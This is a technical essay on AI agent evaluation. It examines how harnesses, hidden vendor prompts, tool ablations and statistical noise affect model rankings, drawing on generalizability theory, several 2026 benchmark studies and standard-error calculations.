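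Three of the six reversals depend on a gap of half a point. GLM-5.1 leads Kimi K2.6 by 52.5 to 52.0 in the Minimal harness, and Kimi K2.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 59.0 to 58.5 in the Improved one. Each score is an average of two runs, so half a point is one problem in one run. Both pairs tied in the first run, which leaves only three reversals.

Six is also the most reversals the experiment could have produced. Two models can finish in only two orders, so at least two of the three harnesses must produce the same order for any pair. If the models had been equally good and chance alone had decided every order, the expected number of reversals would have been 4.5 out of nine, not much less than six.

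The two runs of each combination differed by at most one problem, so rerunning the same problems probably wouldn't change the table much, but using a different set of 100 problems might. If two models each solve ten problems that the other fails, the sampling error in their gap is about 4.5 points. All but one of the nine gaps between models in the table are smaller than this.

The evidence that the harness affects scores is much stronger. All three models improved from Minimal to Improved and again from Improved to Full, gaining 8.5 to 13 points in total. The experiment shows that good harness engineering can affect scores more than the choice among three similar models, but it gives only weak evidence that particular harnesses favour particular models.

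### When does a harness change the ranking?

A change of harness can reverse the order of two models if it helps one more than the other, which is called an interaction. Suppose model A solves 60% of problems and model B solves 55%. If a better harness adds ten points to both, A still leads, 70% to 65%. If it adds two points to A and ten to B, B leads, 65% to 62%.

A harness that adds the same number of points to every model preserves their ranking only if all the models use it. If A scores 60% and B scores 55% in the original harness, and only B is moved to a harness that adds ten points to every model, B would lead by 65% to 60% although A is better in both. Leaderboards that run each model in its native harness can therefore misrank models even if each harness affects all models equally.

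Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use generalizability theory to work out how far such effects undermine a ranking. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out this theory in a 1972 book about measuring human behaviour. The models are like students taking an essay exam, and the harnesses are like the markers. A strict marker who takes five marks off everyone doesn't change who comes first, but a marker who favours long essays might. We have to separate these two kinds of variation to know whether the ranking would stay the same with different markers.

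The theory splits the variation in scores into parts and asks how much of it comes from the differences one wants to measure. For a ranking of models, the reliability *R* is

*R* = *V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model × task)/*t* + *V*(model × harness)/*h* + *V*(rest)/(*t* · *h*)],

where *t* is the number of tasks and *h* the number of harnesses. *V*(model) is the variance due to lasting differences between models, the ones that remain after averaging over all tasks and harnesses of the same sort. *V*(model × task) is large when models are good at different tasks, and *V*(model × harness) is large when different harnesses suit different models. *V*(rest) covers everything else, including luck. *R* runs from 0, when the ranking reflects nothing lasting, to 1, when it would hold up with new tasks and harnesses.

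The formula has no term for the harness alone, because it assumes that every model runs in the same harnesses and a uniform lift cancels out. It also shows what more testing can achieve. As *t* grows, the second and fourth terms in the denominator shrink towards zero, leaving

*V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model × harness)/*h*].

Running more tasks in one harness gives a more precise estimate of how the models rank in that harness, but only testing them in more harnesses can reduce the error due to the choice of harness.

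When evaluators rank model-harness systems, they also want to measure the quality of the harness and how well it fits the model, so both move into the numerator of the fraction. The same results can therefore be a reliable ranking of systems but not of models.

### Applying the formula to 30,859 runs

Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 agent runs, almost all from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of nine benchmarks with 54 models and 13 harnesses. They count each reasoning setting as a separate model. Across the nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of models.

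Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, has the lowest reliability, at 0.148. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise it only to 0.153. None of the nine benchmarks would gain more than about 0.10 this way, and only two could exceed 0.75.

Hardy and colleagues also estimate how well two randomly chosen harnesses would agree on the ranking of models. The estimates range from 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results. A value of 0.151 implies that the interaction between model and harness is roughly five or six times as large as the lasting differences between models. By the formula above, raising the reliability of such a ranking to 0.75 would take about 17 harnesses.

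That number is very rough because Online-Mind2Web has only two harnesses. The 95% interval for their agreement runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so agreement could be almost nil or fairly good. Ten of the benchmark's 13 models ran in both harnesses, but other benchmarks have even less data. USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, has 13 models and two harnesses but only 14 combinations, so just one model ran in both. Its interaction estimate therefore depends mostly on statistical assumptions.

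Evaluators who want to rank models on agent tasks in general can also spread their tasks over more benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that, with the same total number of tasks, reliability would be about 0.44 for a single benchmark and 0.75 for all nine. Averaging over benchmarks cancels some of the advantage a model gets from one benchmark's combination of tasks and harnesses.

### Does the model or the harness matter more?

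In the three-model experiment, scores varied much more with the harness than with the model. But across their nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues find a probability of only about 50% that scores vary more between models than between harnesses.

The two studies measure slightly different things, and they disagree even more when the measures are matched. Hardy and colleagues compare the average effect of models with the average effect of harnesses and keep the interaction between the two separate. Zhang and colleagues' variances for models and harnesses both include that interaction, as a proof in *MedicalHarness* shows. Removing it from their table leaves a variance of 16.67 for harnesses and 0.56 for models, a ratio of about 30.

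The more likely explanation is that the studies sampled differently. Hardy and colleagues' 54 models cover a wide range of ability and reasoning settings, while Zhang and colleagues picked three models of similar ability and built deliberately different harnesses. Whether models or harnesses matter more depends on how close the models are in ability.

*MedicalHarness* supports this explanation. It ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs. Unlike in Hardy and colleagues' data, every model ran in every harness. The researchers served all the models on their own machines with the same software, so no vendor's runtime could affect the results.

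On average over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, their interaction for another 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. The ratio that Zhang and colleagues put at 7.8 was between 0.18 and 0.64 here. But when the researchers dropped two of the five models and kept the same tasks and harnesses, the ratio for questions about long patient histories rose from 0.64 to 1.45, meaning that the harness now affected scores more than the model did.

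The study also shows that it is hard to name a best harness. For each model and kind of task, the researchers compared the leading harness with the runner-up. Only 2 of the 20 leads, both held by Claude Code with gpt-oss-120b, were clearly larger than the uncertainty due to the choice of tasks.

Harnesses affected whether an agent answered more than how well it answered. On the two kinds of task where the researchers measured this, the share of runs that ended with an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by 2 to 6 points. A reader who sees only the final score could mistake frequent timeouts for poor medical knowledge.

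Two harnesses can also reach the same total score by solving different problems. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that, on individual tasks, results vary more with the harness than with the model. Agents with similar overall scores may therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

### How often do rankings reverse?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, provide better evidence on reversals than the coding experiment's nine comparisons. They ran three models in four harnesses on six benchmarks, with four attempts at each task. They also ran a fourth model on four of the benchmarks. ClawMark, one of the six, is the most relevant to VLMs because it simulates several days of office work and includes images.

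| Model, on ClawMark | OpenCode | DeepAgents | Pi CLI | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 | 70.4 | 58.7 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 69.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 63.6 | 52.7 | 52.6 | 61.2 |

Kimi K2.7 comes first in two harnesses and last by at least 40 points in the other two, Pi CLI and Codex. The failure comes from pairing Kimi with those harnesses, since both other models did reasonably well in them and Kimi led on the same tasks elsewhere. A hidden prompt from Kimi's vendor did not cause it, because the researchers ran the model on their own machines.

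It is less clear why Kimi did badly in Pi CLI and Codex. Nearly all of its runs there ended normally, with a result that the grader could read. In 40.5% of its Pi CLI runs, Kimi at some point reasoned about what it would do next but then produced neither a tool call nor any text. This can't be the main cause, because the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others, which also did badly, and the same thing happened in only 6.75% of Codex runs.

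Across all six benchmarks, the three models and four harnesses give 108 comparisons of the kind Zhang and colleagues counted in the coding experiment. By the published average scores, the ranking reverses in 39 of them (36%). Many of these reversals involve tiny gaps, but in 19 of the 108 comparisons, one model leads by at least five points in one harness and trails by at least five in the other. Reversals are therefore common, but less common than in the coding experiment, where the ranking reversed in six of nine comparisons.

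The frequency of reversals also varies greatly between benchmarks. ClawMark has 11 reversals out of 18. VitaBench, which simulates services a customer might use, has none, and MiniMax M3 leads Kimi K2.7 and Qwen3.6-35B in every harness. For VitaBench, the researchers switched off the harnesses' own tools and let agents act only through the benchmark's interface, so the harnesses had less room to differ. The models' scores were also far apart, with Qwen trailing Kimi by at least nine points in every harness.

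ClawMark excluded the fourth model, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, because it doesn't accept images. If the Deepseek-Flash model in *GameReplica* has the same limitation, its score of 4.0 reflects a lack of vision, and the range of 67.6 points between models is partly due to one agent being unable to see the game. Without that model, the range would still be 58.8 points.

### A harness that does the model's work

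Models can get similar scores even when they differ in ability. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example from ComtradeBench, in which agents download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script that used no language model scored 96.8.

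The harness was responsible for much of this. It retried failed downloads, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the records, which left the model almost nothing to decide. The grader accounted for the rest, because it checked only the format of the submission and gave correct and invented records the same mark.

The researchers then let the models make these decisions and compared their records with the correct ones. Eight models that had looked alike now scored from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for two older open-weight models. Changing only the harness or only the grader did not reveal these differences.

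A better harness may not give a fairer comparison. In the coding experiment, the three models' scores were closest together in the Improved harness, which Zhang and colleagues think may have compensated for some of the models' weaknesses. With only 100 problems, that pattern could be due to chance. But to compare models, an evaluator has to leave them the decisions that the benchmark is meant to test. OpenClaw did not do this on Assembly, where another model handled the visual input.

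### Visible harnesses and hidden prompts

These researchers all varied software they could read or at least choose, rather than the instructions a vendor adds inside its own service. Their results therefore apply to hidden prompts only by analogy.

A harness includes a system prompt, so a hidden prompt, like a harness, could plausibly help one model and hurt another. But the harness results, such as GLM-5.1's gain of 13 points, don't show how large a hidden prompt's effect would be. Moving from the Minimal to the Full harness changed the model's memory, tools, error handling and checks on its work, while a hidden prompt only adds text.

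Testing more harnesses doesn't remove the effect of a hidden prompt either, because the vendor adds the same text to the model's input whichever harness sends the request. Suppose Anthropic's service added a sentence that lowered Claude's score by two points in every harness. If an evaluator tried 17 harnesses, the formula would count the loss as a lasting difference between models, and the ranking would look more reliable even though Claude's score was still two points too low.

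## Why does comparing a model with itself help, and when does it fail?

If a hidden sentence in the system prompt lowers Claude's score by two points in every harness, it doesn't distort a comparison of Claude with and without a zoom tool, because both scores are two points too low. Lu and colleagues relied on this reasoning in the chart study. It depends on conditions that can be written out with a little algebra, and vendors' services often don't meet them.

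### What cancels and what remains

Let *a*(*m*) be the score that model *m* would get from its ability alone, and *h*(*m*) the number of points that its hosted runtime adds or takes away. Without the tool, the model's expected score is

*a*(*m*) + *h*(*m*).

Switching on the tool changes the score by *d*(*m*), which is what the evaluator wants to measure. It may also change the runtime's effect, by *g*(*m*) points. The expected score with the tool is then

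*a*(*m*) + *h*(*m*) + *d*(*m*) + *g*(*m*).

The gap between models A and B without the tool is

[*a*(A) − *a*(B)] + [*h*(A) − *h*(B)],

and the evaluator sees only the total. For model A alone, subtracting the score without the tool from the score with it leaves

*d*(A) + *g*(A).

*a* and *h* cancel out, so the evaluator doesn't need to know either. If *g* is zero, the result equals the effect of the tool.

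Claims such as "larger models gain more from the tools" compare two of these gains. The difference between them is

[*d*(A) − *d*(B)] + [*g*(A) − *g*(B)],

which economists call a difference in differences. It includes both values of *g*, so it is safe only if the two runtimes react to the tool by the same amount. An evaluator who uses two closed services usually can't check this.

Suppose that, with no hidden prompt and no tool, A scores 80 and B scores 76. The tool adds 4 points to A's score and 3 to B's, so B scores 79 with it. The table shows what happens to A if its vendor adds a hidden prompt that lowers its score by 6 points.

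| Hidden prompt on A | A without tool | A with tool | A's measured gain | Leader without tool | Leader with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 84 | +4 | A | A |
| In both conditions | 74 | 78 | +4 | B | B |
| Only when tools are supplied | 80 | 78 | −2 | A | B |

If the hidden prompt is present both with and without tools, it reverses the ranking, but the measured gain is still correct. If it is present only with tools, a helpful tool appears harmful, and A appears to gain five points less than B when it actually gains one point more. The ranking without tools is correct in this case, so a within-model comparison isn't always safer.

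For some purposes, −2 is the right answer. A customer who switches on the tool in A's service also gets the prompt, and the score drops by two points. The figure misleads only people who want to know whether the tool itself helps the model.

Even when the prompt stays the same, *h* cancels only if the prompt has the same effect in both conditions. Claude Code's temporary 25-word limit on text between tool calls, for example, has no effect on an agent that makes no tool calls.

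### Services that react to the tool

Haiku's gain of 2.8 points in the chart study may include some *g* because of Anthropic's tool-use prompt, unless Haiku's agent software gave it other tools even in the condition without chart tools.

A service can also change more than the prompt. In the older OpenAI interface that Mao and colleagues used for most of their GPT runs, the models could not reason while they had tools. Removing a tool in an ablation there would also let the model reason, so the model might well score lower with a useful tool than without it.

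Evaluators can avoid this problem by supplying tools in both conditions and changing only which other tools the model gets. In the chart study, Haiku scored 1.7 points higher with the tool that returns the chart's specification than with the interaction tools. Both conditions included a drawing tool, so Anthropic's prompt would have been present in both. This difference is therefore less exposed to *g* than the 2.8-point gain, but it doesn't show whether having tools helped at all.

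### Changing one setting in Minecraft

Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took this approach further in *EviCraft*. They studied agents that call tools such as mineBlock to play Minecraft, a game in which players dig for buried resources. When an agent requests diamond ore, standard versions of these tools look up the nearest ore in the game's loaded data, even if it is behind solid rock and the agent has never seen it. A high score may therefore reflect a search that the tool did for the agent.

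A setting in the runtime built for the study controls what the agent's observations, queries and tools may draw on. In the first condition, they draw only on what the agent has seen or touched, and in the second, on everything loaded around it. The agent's instructions and tool descriptions are the same in both conditions, so any vendor software that reacts to the presence of tools should react the same way in both.

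Six models that accept images played in ten worlds, with five runs per world in each condition. All runs in a world started from the same saved state. If *Y*(*w*, all) and *Y*(*w*, seen) are a model's average scores in world *w* under the two conditions, the estimated effect is

(1/10) · Σ [*Y*(*w*, all) − *Y*(*w*, seen)],

where the sum runs over the ten worlds. An easy world raises both averages, so its easiness cancels in the same way as *h*.

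On a survival task scored from 0 to 300, access to the loaded data raised DeepSeek v4.1 Flash's score by 37.2 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 43.6. Both models improved in all ten worlds. The researchers ran DeepSeek on their own machines but reached Kimi through a commercial service. Kimi's lead over DeepSeek when both were limited to what they had seen (154.4 to 139.6) could therefore come from the model, the way it was served, or both. Kimi's 43.6-point gain doesn't have this problem if its service stayed the same in both conditions.

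Even this single setting changed three things at once. The loaded data ignores walls, covers a different range from the agent's sight and isn't forgotten in the same way. Yi and colleagues therefore tested these differences separately. Letting the agent see through walls, while keeping the other limits, closed 93% of the gap for DeepSeek and 96% for GLM 5.3 Flash. This is strong evidence that seeing the hidden ore, rather than the differences in range or memory, produced most of the effect.

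### Updates between the two runs

Using the same worlds in both conditions doesn't help if the vendor changes its service between them. If an evaluator runs every task without the tool one week and with it the next, the effect of any update in between becomes part of the measured gain. Claude Code's word limits, which lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%, took effect on 16 April 2026. Someone who tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code without a tool on 15 April and with it on 17 April could have missed a real gain of that size. Requesting the same model on both days would not have prevented this, because the model hadn't changed.

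If an evaluator runs both conditions of each task within minutes of each other, in random order, the effect of a model update is spread over both. Repeating some of the baseline at the end can reveal a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a related check called a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If the first and last baselines differ by three points, a three-point gain from a tool is weak evidence that the tool helped.

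### What else arrives with a tool

Giving a model a tool also gives it a longer prompt, a format for tool calls, extra rounds of interaction and often more text to write. The term *d* includes the effects of all these changes, so a researcher can estimate *d* correctly and still be wrong about why the score changed.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, separated some of these parts. Their tasks had no images. One set consisted of school mathematics problems padded with related but useless text, and the tool was a calculator. They tested four conditions, each adding one part to the last. GPT-4.1-mini's scores were:

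| Condition | Accuracy | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no tool | 90.7% | |
| Prompt in the tool-calling format, still no tool | 86.8% | −4.0 |
| Calculator that returns only a placeholder | 48.8% | −37.9 |
| Working calculator | 76.6% | +27.8 |

Comparing all the conditions shows that getting real results from the calculator raises the model's score by 27.8 points, but entering the tool-calling loop lowers it by more than that. A simple ablation that compared only the first and last rows would show just the net effect, a 14.1-point drop with the calculator.

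The sizes of these two steps are uncertain, because returning a placeholder instead of a sum may cause errors that a working calculator never would. If so, the third row is too low, which overstates the drop from the loop and the gain from the results by the same amount. The total of −14.1 isn't affected.

Guo, Yu and colleagues did something similar with images in *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (June 2026). They tested two open agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which write Python code to process a picture or calculate something. In one example, an agent had to name the material of a glove in a photograph. It wrote code that only displayed the same photograph again, then answered correctly. A model without tools also answered correctly.

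The researchers first compared each agent with a version of itself that had instructions not to write code. They then edited the records of runs with tools and had the agent answer again. In one edit they kept the code but blanked the result. In the other they kept the result but deleted the code. The scores on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, were:

| Condition | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
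|---|---|---|
| Tools on | 88.1% | 87.7% |
| Tools forbidden | 83.3% | 87.2% |
| Code kept, result blanked | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| Result kept, code deleted | 80.2% | 87.6% |

The usual comparison, between the first two rows, shows DeepEyesV2 gaining 4.8 points from tools. But the agent keeps 3.8 of those points when it never sees what its code returned. Seeing the result therefore adds about one point, which is less than the largest variation between repeated runs in this study (1.3 points). Writing the code may help by making the model set out the numbers it needs. Some of the gain may also come from extra computation, since DeepEyesV2 wrote an average of 262 tokens per question with tools and 119 without them.

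A simpler problem is that Thyme called a tool on only 9 of the 2,500 questions, so its tool calls could change its score by at most 0.36 points. Most of the small differences in its column must therefore come from chance or from the changed instructions. Researchers should check that a model used the tool before interpreting an ablation.

Deleting the code lowered DeepEyesV2's score below what it got with no tools at all. The deletion left a result in the record without the request for it, which the agent's training hadn't prepared it for. The edits themselves can therefore lower a score. Forbidding tools may also put an agent at a disadvantage if it was trained to use them.

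Tools can increase or decrease the amount of computation a model uses. On V* Bench, which tests perception of small details, DeepEyesV2 wrote 354 tokens per question with tools and 56 without. On the mathematics benchmark MathVision, it wrote 904 with tools and 1,626 without. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) found that tools generally raised token use in three web-browsing systems. An evaluator who suspects that extra computation explains a gain can test this by letting the model use a comparable amount of computation without tools.

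Guo and colleagues also compared which problems the agents solved with and without tools. Across 15 benchmarks, 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools were also solved by DeepEyesV2 with tools forbidden, by a separate model trained on similar material without tool calls, or by both. For Thyme the figure was 96.0%. Counting success in either setting makes a high overlap more likely. Based on the study's figures for each benchmark, DeepEyesV2 with tools forbidden solved about 85% of the problems it had solved with tools.

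The remaining 15% doesn't measure what tools add, because two runs with tools would also differ somewhat. Among the questions on which DeepEyesV2 called a tool, it answered 9.3% correctly only with tools and 9.4% correctly only without them. The average gain can therefore be near zero even when many answers change, although the study doesn't show how many of these changes were due to chance.

### Gains near the top of the scale

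A model that already answers 97% of questions correctly can gain at most three points, however useful the tool is. Log-odds give a way to compare gains at different starting points. If *p* is the share of correct answers, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.65 and gives a new share of

*p*′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + 0.5))).

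This raises one model from 78% to about 85% and another from 95% to about 97%. The same improvement in log-odds therefore looks like seven percentage points for the first model and two for the second.

This matters for the chart study, where the Qwen models started much higher than Haiku. In percentage points, Haiku gained 2.8 and Qwen3-VL-235B gained 0.9. In log-odds, the order reverses, with Haiku gaining 0.17 and Qwen3-VL-235B gaining 0.21. The tools removed about an eighth of Haiku's errors and almost a fifth of Qwen3-VL-235B's. Someone who loses money on each wrong answer will care about percentage points, while someone studying how tools interact with ability may prefer log-odds. But a claim about which model gains more is weak if it holds on only one scale.

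A ceiling on scores can also stop *h* from cancelling. Suppose a model would score 95% on its own but scores 78% with a fixed hidden prompt. A tool that adds 0.5 to its log-odds in both cases would raise the score by seven points with the prompt and two without it. In the algebra above, the extra five points belong to *g*, even though the vendor's software never reacted to the tool. An evaluator who measured the seven-point gain would be right that the tool helps but would overestimate how much it helps without the prompt.

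A similar problem occurs at the bottom of the scale. In the Minecraft study, Qwen 3.5 9B scored only 46.2 when limited to what it had seen, and gained 10 points from the loaded data (95% interval −0.4 to 23.2). An agent that rarely makes the tools for mining diamonds gains little from knowing where they are.

### Is the gain larger than chance?

Testing a model on the same questions in both conditions also makes the comparison more precise. Hard questions tend to be hard with or without the tool, so subtracting one score from the other on each question removes much of the variation between questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the methods for such paired comparisons.

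For question *i*, let *D*ᵢ be 1 if the model is right only with the tool, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. The average of *D*ᵢ over all *n* questions is the gain. If *b* is the share of questions with *D*ᵢ = 1 and *c* the share with *D*ᵢ = −1, the standard error of the gain is about

√([*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / *n*).

On ChartQA, for example, DeepEyesV2 answered 8.8% of the 2,500 questions correctly only with tools and 3.8% correctly only without them. The standard error of the 5-point difference in accuracy is √([0.088 + 0.038 − 0.0025]/2500), or about 0.70 points. Treating the two conditions as separate samples would give 0.99 points. Pairing the answers by question therefore reduces the standard error about as much as doubling the number of questions would.

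Averaging several answers to each question reduces the error further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing alone leaves a standard error of about 4 points, and adding averaging reduces it to 1–2 points (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, 2025).

Lu and colleagues published totals for each condition, which don't show *b* and *c*. A rough calculation has to ignore the pairing and use

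√([*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / *n*),

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the shares of correct answers without and with the tools. For Haiku this is √([0.778 · 0.222 + 0.806 · 0.194]/6706), or 0.70 points. Its gain of 2.8 points is about four standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. For Qwen-VL-Max, the standard error is 0.28 points, so its gain of 0.2 is well within the noise. Pairing could rescue that gain only if the tools had changed fewer than about 45 of the 6,706 answers. That is unlikely, because the model redrew every chart in each condition.

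These calculations treat the answers as independent, and they aren't. The model answers about 13 questions from each copied chart, so one misread bar may spoil several answers. Statisticians call a group of linked questions like this a cluster. The standard error for clustered questions is

(1/*n*) · √(Σ [sum of (*D*ᵢ − *D̄*) within the chart]²),

where the outer sum runs over charts and *D̄* is the average gain. When answers on the same chart change together, the sum for that chart is large, and so is the error.

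With *k* questions per chart, clustering multiplies the standard error by roughly √(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between the changes on two questions about the same chart. With *k* = 13.4 and *ρ* = 0.1, Haiku's standard error rises from 0.70 to about 1.05 points, and its gain is still more than two and a half standard errors. If *ρ* were above about 0.25, the gain would be less than two standard errors, and the evidence for a real effect would be much weaker. The published totals aren't enough to estimate *ρ*.

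A correction of that size is realistic. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* as finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. Tripling Haiku's standard error would bring it to 2.1 points. Pairing would reduce the standard error, by an amount that also depends on the individual answers.

The simplest solution is to treat each chart as one observation. Haiku's accuracy, averaged this way, rose from 79.4% to 82.0%, a gain of 2.6 points over 500 charts. Resampling the charts many times with replacement then shows how much the average gain varies. Yi and colleagues resampled whole Minecraft worlds in the same way. Because they had only ten worlds, they also checked their intervals with an exact test, which led to the same conclusions.

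No standard error includes *g*, however, so none of these corrections would reveal a point that Anthropic's tool prompt had taken from Haiku's score.

### Two models without their tools

Su, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTVISTA*, removed tools from two models from different vendors. Their benchmark has 209 tasks based on real photographs and screenshots. In one, the agent has to match a floor across several pictures, find the product online and calculate the cost of covering a room. The agents could search the web, search for images, open pages and run code, including to crop or measure a picture.

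| Tools available | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.3% (57 tasks) | 17.7% (37 tasks) |
| Search and web pages only | 26.3% (55 tasks) | 13.4% (28 tasks) |
| Image processing only | 20.1% (42 tasks) | 17.2% (36 tasks) |
| None | 18.2% (38 tasks) | 13.4% (28 tasks) |

The researchers conclude that Gemini benefits mainly from search and Claude mainly from manipulating images. The scores fit that conclusion, since search alone brought Gemini within two tasks of its full score and image processing alone brought Claude within one task of its own.

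With only 209 tasks, though, the evidence is weak. If we ignore the pairing, Gemini's gain of 9.1 points from all the tools is just over two standard errors, and Claude's gain of 4.3 points is just over one. The evidence that the models differ is weaker still. Search alone added 8.1 points for Gemini and nothing for Claude, but the standard error of that difference is about five points. Results for each task would allow a paired calculation, which might show whether these effects are real.

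The conditions also changed several things at once. Removing the code tool took away calculations and checks as well as cropping, so Claude's loss of 4.3 points in the search-only condition may have little to do with seeing. Su and colleagues also adapted the prompts slightly to match the available tools. Removing tools doesn't test their suggestion that Gemini does well with search because it perceives images well enough to extract reliable clues, though that may be true.

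The benchmark's tasks favour tool use, possibly more for Gemini than for Claude. The researchers removed tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve without tools. If Gemini 3 Pro can solve many of the same tasks unaided, this filter lowered its score without tools more than Claude's and made its gain from tools look larger. The bias would remain even if neither vendor's service reacted to the tools, because the filter selected tasks by their results without tools.

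The ablation supports the narrower claim that, with these prompts and on tasks chosen to need tools, Gemini solved 19 more tasks with the full set of tools than with none.

### The price of the method

Within-model comparisons remove the difference in *h*, but they also remove the difference in *a*, so they can't show which model is better, no matter how many tools an evaluator tests.

The gain may also apply only to the setup in which the evaluator measured it. Yi and colleagues repeated the Minecraft comparison for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash in a second harness, using the same worlds and two different sets of tools. Access to the loaded data added 37.2 points in the original harness, and 43.6 and 55.2 points in the second.

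In other cases, even the direction of an effect may not carry over to another model. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) tested coding agents that had to do everything by running code. On SWE-bench, the restriction lowered the adjusted cost of running Codex by 19.9%, while Claude's rose by 14.4%, though that increase was not statistically significant.

A hidden prompt could make a similar difference. If a vendor's prompt discourages long chains of tool calls, a zoom tool may appear useless, then become valuable once the vendor deletes that instruction. Both measurements would be correct. Likewise, Haiku's gain of 2.8 points applies to Haiku with whatever text Anthropic's service was adding when Lu and colleagues ran it.

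## Can a shared harness make a ranking across vendors fair?

Evaluators can't swap the runtimes of closed models, but they can run every model in the same harness. Many researchers regard a shared harness as the fair way to rank models. Others object that any single harness favours some models, or that customers don't use the models that way. The choice of harness mattered in November 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra in a shared harness, but probably finished slightly behind it when each model could use its own vendor's features.

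### Fixing the harness like the air in a wind tunnel

Zhu and colleagues compare a shared harness to a wind tunnel. Engineers compare two wings by testing both in a tunnel with the same air density, temperature and speed, rather than on different aircraft in different weather. The test shows what the wing contributes, although it doesn't reproduce a real flight.

A shared harness for agents would use one way of calling the model, one memory format, one tool-call parser, and fixed versions of everything in the environment. Each benchmark would keep its own tasks and tools. A customer-service test could still tell the agent to act as a customer-service worker, because that instruction is part of the task.

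The prompts that Zhu and colleagues would standardize now vary widely. The prompt in BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls, has about 200 words and only sets the output format. The prompt in smolagents, an open-source agent library, has about 2,000 words and includes worked examples and a procedure for making and revising plans. If a model scores higher with the smolagents prompt, part of its score is due to the prompt's author.

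Environments can differ even within the same benchmark. BrowseComp tests agents on the live web. When other researchers rebuilt it with saved copies of pages, they found that many of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible. Two models tested months apart may therefore have faced different tests.

Epoch AI published a similar view in a newsletter that gives its authors' opinions, not the organisation's. They consider a standardized harness such as mini-SWE-agent, a simple program for coding agents, "usually enough" for comparing models. They warn that customizing the harness for each model risks tuning it to the test. A shared harness is also practical, since the Holistic Agent Leaderboard has already run many models through one.

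The main objection to a shared harness is that it can suit one model better than another. A fixed harness is therefore fair only for the conditions it represents. Wind tunnel tests have the same limit, since a wing designed for supersonic flight would do badly in slow air. Engineers therefore test at the speed of intended use, or at several speeds.

Zhu and colleagues also compare agents to graphics cards, which reviewers test with the same computer, driver and workload. The analogy works less well across vendors, because Nvidia and AMD each write the driver for their own cards and a reviewer comparing the two can't use the same driver for both. Similarly, a researcher comparing closed models from different vendors can't hold the hosted runtime fixed.

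### Disclosing the harness, or varying it

Zhang and colleagues accept two ways to compare models. One runs every model in the same harness. The other is a factorial design, which runs every model in every harness and reports how much the scores depend on the model and how much on the harness. In either case, they insist that researchers disclose the harness, because a reader who doesn't know it can't tell how far a ranking applies.

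They argue that any fixed harness contains choices that affect some models differently from others. For example, a harness that makes an agent check its own work should help a model that is often confidently wrong more than a cautious one. Using that harness as the standard would favour the overconfident model, even though every model ran the same code.

Another example from Zhang and colleagues supports a fixed harness better than it supports their own point. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, adding a search assistant called WarpGrep reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They treat this as a visible interaction between model and harness. But they also report that WarpGrep added 2.1 to 2.2 points across models, so giving it to both could change the gap by only about 0.1 points. Unless the two were almost tied, the reversal must come from giving the assistant to only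 one model, which a shared harness would have prevented.

Disclosure alone doesn't make an unequal comparison fair. If one model ran with WarpGrep and its rival without it, readers of a footnote saying so will know not to trust the ranking, but they still won't know which model is better. They could learn more from a factorial design, which tests every model in every harness, but ten models in five harnesses would take fifty sets of runs instead of ten. The results may also show that no single order holds across all five harnesses. Someone choosing a model for a particular harness would still have to look at the results for that harness.

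### Ranking the products that customers use

Vendors often prefer comparisons that let each model use the features built for it. OpenAI argued for this approach after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark, run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, places agents in games without explaining the rules or goals. Its official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action.

For *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI ran the model with two features of its newer interface. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's reasoning from one step to the next, and "compaction" summarizes old material when the record gets too long. The score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

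OpenAI points out that commercial developers fit their harnesses to each model. A developer building a game-playing agent would have no reason to discard reasoning that the service can keep. The lower score therefore comes from a setup that GPT-5.6 Sol's customers would probably avoid. Epoch AI's newsletter similarly recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do.

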